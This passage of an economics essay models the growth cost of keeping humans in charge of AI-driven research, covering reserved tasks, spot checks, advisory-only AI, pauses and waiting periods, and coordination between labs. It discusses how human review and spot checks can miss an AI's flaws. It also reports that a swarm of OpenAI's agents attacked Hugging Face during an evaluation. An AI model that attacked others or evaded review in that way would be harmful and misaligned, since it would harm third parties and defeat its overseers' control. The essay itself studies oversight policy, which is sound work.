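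So research is the better use of AI while AI is scarce, provided that AI can do it. When AI is plentiful, Epoch is right that using it throughout the economy would raise output more. Ten times as much labour everywhere would raise output about fourfold, while ten times as much research would at most double it. Companies may still choose to use AI for ordinary jobs even while it is scarce because, as Epoch points out, they capture only a small part of the benefits of their research. Epoch's forecast of where AI companies will earn their money is therefore more convincing than its forecast of what will drive growth.

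The order of automation may also differ between fields. AI research needs no tissue samples, its researchers earn high salaries, and few regulations require a person to do the work. By Anthropic's own ratings, Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research in August 2026, far more than the economy-wide forecasts assume for that year. This is evidence against Epoch's order in AI research, but not in medicine.

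Those who consider research the largest channel argue that its gains compound. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026) distinguish ordinary innovations, whose effect on growth fades once everyone has adopted them, from two kinds with long-lasting effects. One is a technology with a great many uses, such as electricity, that keeps improving and leads to further inventions. The other, which they call an invention in the method of invention, makes research more efficient, for example by improving how researchers observe or analyse what they study. They find suggestive evidence that generative AI is both.

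History suggests that inventions that automate some research don't necessarily speed up growth. In a passage quoted by Conversable Economist, Charles Jones points out that many of the great technologies of the past 150 years automated part of creating ideas. US income per person still grew at about 2 per cent a year over that period. Conversable Economist suggests that the economy may have needed all of those innovations just to keep growing at that pace. In that case, the 2 per cent trend already includes the effect of steadily improving research tools, and AI will raise growth only if it improves research faster than they did. A forecast that includes research therefore isn't necessarily high. In Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent by 2075.

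GDP may also be the wrong measure of the research benefits that these forecasts leave out. Conversable Economist suggests that research with AI could give people decades more of healthy life, and that such gains may matter more than economic growth. None of the forecasts in the table would include these gains.

### From discovery to measured productivity

A discovery raises productivity only after someone has tested it, turned it into a product and persuaded companies to change how they work. Aghion and Bunel mention GNoME, an AI system that suggests new materials. It can propose millions of candidates, but researchers still have to check them by experiment.

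Adoption can take longer than the research. Productivity gains from electricity arrived about thirty years after its invention, because factories at first kept their machines arranged around one central drive shaft. In the 1910s, small electric motors finally let them place each machine where it was needed, which led to the assembly line. Arnon finds that even technologies that spread fairly quickly, such as personal computers and cloud computing, reached only 40 to 50 per cent of workers within a decade of launch.

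The last section's main example, with growth of 2 per cent a year without AI, shows how much such delays matter. Suppose an AI assistant steadily doubles researchers' output over ten years and then stops improving. The table shows how much this raises productivity above its level without AI, depending on how long discoveries take to have an effect.

| Delay | After 10 years | After 20 years | After 30 years |
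|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.7% | 17% | 21% |
| 5 years | 2.2% | 13% | 19% |
| 10 years | 0% | 7.7% | 17% |

Every row in the table eventually reaches 26 per cent, but in the first decade research adds more than 0.7 points a year without a delay, about 0.2 points with a delay of five years, and nothing with a delay of ten. Acemoglu's decision to set science aside is therefore reasonable for a ten-year forecast if delays are long. It would be much less reasonable for Arnon's projections, which extend to 2075. He puts the gain from AI at nearly 3 per cent by 2055, whereas doubling research effort would add 17 per cent by then, even with the longest delay. The doubling is only an assumption, but even a much smaller increase in research effort would add more than his total.

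Delays are probably shortest in AI research, since developers can use a better training method in their next model. The forecasts let AI improve, but at a pace the forecaster fixes in advance. Aghion and Bunel's sources imply that if computing costs fell by 50 per cent a year instead of 22, AI would be worth using for about 80 per cent of exposed tasks within ten years, instead of 50. This would raise Aghion and Bunel's estimate from 0.68 to 1.09 percentage points a year.

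AI that greatly sped up research on chips and software could add 0.4 points to a ten-year forecast, even if it led to no new medicines or materials. That figure depends on companies adopting AI as soon as it is worth the cost. If they adopt it as slowly as they adopted personal computers, much of the gain will come after the ten years.

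## What growth is given up if humans stay in charge of research?

In the models so far, people mostly keep research tasks because AI can't do them. A lab or a government could also keep people on tasks that AI could do, so that people decide what to study or approve results before anyone acts on them. Some proposals build this restriction into the AI. For example, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues have proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict without pursuing goals, so people would have to decide what to do with its answers. A rule that keeps people on these tasks slows research just as much as a limit on AI's abilities would, but people can change the rule when the lost growth becomes too great.

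### What it costs to reserve 5 per cent of tasks

The cost follows from the formula for research effort that Tadepalli uses. Suppose AI could do every research task, but a rule reserves 5 per cent of them for people. With one researcher (L = 1) and σ = 0.5, research effort is

R = 1 / (0.95²/X + 0.05²)

when AI input, X, is worth more than 19 researchers. Below 19 the rule has no effect and R is 1 + X, the same as without it. The table shows how much research effort the rule costs, with two other reserved shares for comparison.

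| AI input per researcher | Research effort without a rule | Research effort, 5% reserved | Loss, 1% reserved | Loss, 5% reserved | Loss, 20% reserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 13% |
| 100 | 101 | 87 | 0 | 14% | 79% |
| 1,000 | 1,001 | 294 | 8% | 71% | 98% |
| 10,000 | 10,001 | 386 | 50% | 96% | 99.8% |

If AI is equivalent to ten researchers, the tasks reserved for humans take up only about half of one person's time. If it is equivalent to 1,000 researchers, one person has far too little time for those tasks, and research effort can never exceed 400 times what that person achieves alone.

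OpenAI's agents worked about 3.1 days for every day of human work in August 2026, so a 5 per cent reserve would probably not reduce an AI lab's research effort today. But if AI labour grew 21-fold a year, as in the illustration of MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument, AI input would rise from the equivalent of 19 researchers to 10,000 in about two years, and the share of research effort lost to the rule would rise from zero to 96 per cent.

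The loss of growth is smaller if researchers duplicate each other's work. A 71 per cent loss of research effort initially cuts growth by 71 per cent if λ is 1, but by 46 per cent if λ is 0.5. With λ = 1 and β = 3, a lasting 14 per cent loss of research effort eventually leaves technology 5 per cent lower than it would otherwise be, and a 71 per cent loss leaves it a third lower. In software, where β is 0.8, a 71 per cent loss leaves technology 78 per cent lower.

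These figures assume that the rule doesn't affect the amount of AI. If better technology produces more AI researchers, the rule also slows the growth of AI. Where full automation would have made growth explode, a permanent reserve prevents the explosion. The loss then has no upper limit, although it would take about 75 years to show in Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation.

### Quicker decisions and spot checks

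Less growth is given up if AI helps people with the reserved tasks. Suppose it collects the evidence for each decision, so that the researcher decides ten times as fast. This has the same effect as giving the reserved tasks to ten people, so the ceiling rises from 400 to 4,000, and the rule doesn't reduce growth until AI input passes 190 researchers.

Checking one result in ten instead of every result has the same effect in the formula. The loss of safety depends on the kind of error. A reviewer who picks one result in ten at random misses a single flawed result nine times out of ten. But if the AI repeats the same flaw in 44 results, the reviewer has a 99 per cent chance of seeing at least one of them. Spot checks can therefore catch a repeated flaw but will usually miss a single dangerous mistake, and they work only if the reviewer recognises the flaw. They also don't help in deciding what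 to study.

The next table keeps the reserve at 5 per cent and shows the loss of research effort under different assumptions.

| Assumption | Loss at X = 100 | Loss at X = 1,000 | Loss at X = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main example, σ = 0.5 | 14% | 71% | 96% |
| Decisions ten times as fast, or one result in ten checked | 0 | 13% | 71% |
| People half as productive at reserved tasks | 29% | 83% | 98% |
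| σ = 0.3 | 38% | 93% | 99% |
| σ = 0.61 | 10% | 49% | 86% |

Faster human decisions only postpone the loss of growth. Each time AI input grows tenfold, people have to become ten times faster, or check a tenth as many results, to keep the loss the same. After a few rounds, it is doubtful that people are still in charge in any useful sense.

The calculation also assumes that people do the reserved tasks as well as AI would, only more slowly. This may be wrong for choosing experiments, the task that people most want to keep. In the AI Futures model, if AI chose experiments twice as well as people, making a lab follow its people's choices would halve research effort from the first day, however little AI the lab had. Letting people veto the AI's choices without having to replace them would reduce research effort much less.

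### Why AI that only advises falls behind

A stricter rule would let AI advise people but never work alone. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) compares autonomous and non-autonomous AI in a model of office work where people differ in how much they know. Each worker takes on one problem at a time and produces one unit of output if she solves it. If she can't, she can ask someone more knowledgeable, which takes up some of that person's time. Autonomous AI can take on problems itself or help workers who get stuck, while non-autonomous AI can only help.

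Total output is always higher with autonomous AI than with AI that can only advise. An adviser can help only with the problems people are working on, so when computing power is plentiful, some of it goes unused and its rental price falls to zero. Ide and Talamàs don't estimate the size of the gap, but their assumptions imply that it can be very large. With advice only, output can't exceed one unit per person, because each person works on one problem. If AI can solve half of all problems and there is enough computing power for 100 AI agents per person, autonomous agents produce about 50 units per person without human help.

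That example exaggerates the loss in research. The model adds human and AI work together, so it has no equivalent of the bottlenecks that arise when σ is below 1. An AI lab also has other uses for spare computing power, such as larger experiments. The model is also static, so it leaves out the effect of today's research on tomorrow's.

Ide and Talamàs find that the least knowledgeable workers gain most from AI that only advises, since it helps them without competing for their work. The most knowledgeable workers prefer autonomous AI, which can do routine work for them. If research labs work the same way, a rule that keeps AI in an advisory role would tend to be worse for senior scientists than for junior ones.

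In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern argues that AI that only advises would lose out to AI that acts, for two reasons, the first of which is speed. If a person accounts for half of the delay in a trading system, better software can never make the system more than twice as fast. This is Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, and it is equivalent to the task model with σ = 0, where reserving 5 per cent of tasks for people limits research effort to 20 times what people achieve alone, instead of 400 times.

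Gwern's second reason is that acting makes an AI better at learning. An AI that chooses which data to study, or which experiment to run next, learns more from the same effort than one that receives a fixed set of data. In statistics, experiments that are adjusted as results come in can be more efficient by 50 per cent or more than experiments in which effort is divided evenly from the start. Gwern adds that an agent can choose only to give advice, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best adviser.

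This last argument holds only if the agent learns when it is better not to act, as Gwern acknowledges. It also doesn't show how much better the agent would be. Modern language models gain much of their ability by learning to predict existing text, which doesn't require them to act, so the loss from restricting them may be modest in some fields. It is probably larger in research, where choosing the next experiment is a large part of the work.

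Gwern's best evidence is from "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. Later, the program did most of the work, but players still helped it win by choosing among its suggestions. From about 2007, human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games. Chess shows that human control can go from useful to harmful as AI improves. But every chess game ends with a clear result, while a research lab may wait years to learn whether it chose the right question.

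### What the lost growth could buy

The main reason to accept slower growth is that AI outside human control could cause a catastrophe. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Charles Jones (2023) asks how much risk of human extinction would be worth taking for faster growth. In his model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10 per cent but carries a probability δ of killing everyone. A year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. Using the AI for another year is therefore worthwhile if six times δ is less than 10 per cent.

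Using AI is worthwhile at a risk of 1 per cent a year but not at 2 per cent. The value of a year of life rises as people get richer, so eventually even the 1 per cent risk is not worth taking. When that happens depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

| γ | Years of AI use at 1% risk | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
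| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57-fold | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27-fold | 2% |

Even explosive growth doesn't change the cautious answers much. If γ is 2 or more, more consumption can improve a life only up to a limit. With Jones's figures, unlimited consumption at γ = 2 would raise the value of a life by a sixth, which would justify a one-off extinction risk of at most 14 per cent.

Jones compares using AI with stopping it, but the same reasoning applies to a rule that makes AI slower and safer. At today's US values, cutting the annual extinction risk by 1 percentage point is worth giving up 6 points of growth. Suppose that growth would be 10 per cent a year without the rule and would fall in proportion to research effort. If AI input is worth 100 researchers, the 5 per cent reserve lowers growth by 1.4 points, which is worthwhile if it cuts the annual risk by at least about 0.23 points. If AI input is worth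 1,000 researchers, the reserve lowers growth by 7.1 points. With a risk of 1 per cent a year, that is too much even if the rule removed the risk entirely. With a risk of 2 per cent, the rule would be worthwhile if it removed at least about 60 per cent of it.

These are only illustrations, because the two most important numbers are missing. Jones describes his risk rates of 1 and 2 per cent as "completely made up", and his paper contains no estimate of how much human control would reduce the risk. Even if human control gives up little growth now, it would probably give up more as the need for it rises. Jones points out that the AI that could raise living standards most is also the AI most likely to be dangerous.

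However, Jones finds that if AI leads to technologies that extend people's lives, much larger risks become acceptable, because the benefits are then also measured in lives. By the same logic, a rule that slows medical research reduces growth and also leads to deaths that earlier treatments would have prevented.

Human review could also speed up research when there is no catastrophe to avert, by catching mistakes that waste effort. With AI worth 100 researchers, the reserve reduces research effort by 14 per cent, so it speeds up progress if it prevents mistakes that would waste more than that. With AI worth 1,000 researchers, it would have to prevent the waste of more than 71 per cent. Early on, human review seems able to prevent enough waste, because AI researchers that all share a mistaken belief may build on it for months before a result contradicts them.

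But review may be less effective in practice than in theory. Gwern expects people to check an AI's answers less as they come to trust it, and points to US drone operators, who may be starting to approve decisions without real scrutiny under operational pressure. Review would then slow the lab just as much but add little safety.

Researchers who no longer run experiments may also become worse at reviewing them, just as drivers who always follow satellite navigation stop learning the roads. If researchers became half as productive at the reserved tasks, the loss at X = 1,000 would rise from 71 to 83 per cent. Giving AI those tasks as well would erode human skills even faster. If AI later failed or proved dangerous, a society without experienced researchers would have nobody to take over. Neither Gwern nor the growth models account for the value of keeping experienced researchers as insurance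 against this.

### An extra year or two

A government or company can also slow AI temporarily, without reserving tasks for humans permanently. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for this in September because AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI (recursive self-improvement), and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation in July. He argued that developers could greatly reduce the risk if a slowdown gave them "an extra year or two" before AI reached critical levels of capability and they used that time to make AI safer.

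Growth models can be used to estimate roughly how much is lost by delaying fully developed AI. Suppose it would make technology grow 10 per cent a year, and that growth stays at 2 per cent until then. A one-year delay leaves technology about 8 per cent lower at every later date than it would otherwise have been, and a two-year delay leaves it about 15 per cent lower. This loss is large, but it stops growing once the delay is over, while the loss from permanently reserving research work for humans grows every year that AI becomes more plentiful. By Jones's valuation, the two-year delay would be worthwhile if it cut the total risk of extinction by about 2.7 percentage points.

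The lives lost to a delay may matter more than the lost growth. In the same essay, Amodei predicts that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years. If he is right, a delay of a year or two would mean that many people die who would otherwise have been cured, unless governments exempted medical research.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its successor with no human involvement. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, the law would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait.

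A waiting period limits how quickly successive models can build on each other. A 90-day wait allows at most four successive models a year, and a 14-day wait at most 26. The wait gives up little growth while companies take months to develop each model, but a great deal if AI could do it in weeks. Similarly, the reserve for human tasks has no effect until AI is fast.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks a 14-day wait for each new model is hopelessly short. He supposes that once recursive self-improvement takes off, six more generations of models would bring AI to the level of capability that worries him. Six waits of 14 days add up to 12 weeks. Six waits of 60 to 90 days add up to 1 to 1.5 years, roughly the extra time that Amodei asked for in September. These totals probably overestimate the delay, because the previous model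 can keep doing research while the new one waits.

The best length of a pause is even harder to calculate than the growth it would give up. *‘The AI Dilemma’: An Extension for EAs and a Summary for Non-economists* extends Jones's model to this question. In August 2025 its author reported an error in the code for this calculation, and the corrected code recommends a pause in some cases. A small mistake can therefore change the answer even when people agree on the assumptions. The value of a pause also depends on what safety researchers would achieve during it, which these models have no equation for.

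### Who pays for human control

If one AI lab keeps people in charge and its rivals don't, most of the slowdown falls on that lab. Suppose two labs start level, λ is 1, and only one has the 5 per cent reserve. The careful lab falls behind by a little under two months a year when AI is worth 100 researchers per person, and by more than eight months a year when it is worth 1,000. These figures somewhat overstate the gap, because the careful lab can copy what its rivals publish and still has easier discoveries left to make.

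Even the smaller loss matters when the labs are close together. Anthropic has delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. *Skynet With A Press Office* (Freedom Bunker, 2026), a polemical article, quotes Amodei as calling this delay "very substantial" because US labs are rarely more than a few months apart. He puts the US labs' lead over Chinese models at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases.

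Investors didn't seem to mind the announcement. Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading that day. One day's share price is weak evidence, but it fits the view that a reputation for caution can be valuable to a company. Amodei says this reputation also helps with recruitment, because many employees chose Anthropic for its responsible practices, and that this pushes other companies to copy them.

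If one lab holds back, world growth falls only a little, because other labs continue the research. For the same reason, the world becomes only a little safer, apart from avoiding accidents at that lab. If a rule binds everyone, no company loses its place, but everybody gives up some growth, and everybody is safer if human control works. Amodei's claim that a coordinated slowdown needn't sacrifice commercial advantage or the US lead is therefore reasonable. But he is describing an advantage over rivals, and customers and patients would still have to wait longer for what AI could give them.

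A national rule solves the problem only among the companies it covers. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports Amodei's condition that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, which limits how long a purely American slowdown can last. Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making AI safe will take many years of slowdown, far longer than the US lead, so it probably needs an agreement with China. The project favors pausing AI research as soon as possible and trying to negotiate such an agreement. A slowdown of a year or two gives up a modest amount of growth, but if Lifland is right about the time needed, it may also bring only a modest benefit.

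Companies have found it easier to agree than governments have. According to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported Amodei's September proposal, while President Trump rejected a slowdown and the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called it an attempt to hold China back. The US and Chinese governments have since set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which falls far short of a shared limit on research.

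Even a binding agreement would become harder to keep as AI improved. Under the 5 per cent reserve, a lab that secretly dropped the rule would gain nothing while AI was worth ten researchers per person. If AI were worth 100, the lab would do 16 per cent more research than its honest rivals. At 1,000 it would do more than three times as much, and at 10,000 about 26 times as much. Inspectors would therefore need to be in place well before a lab could gain by breaking the rule. The outside evaluators that Anthropic has begun to let in would be a start, if its competitors accepted them too.
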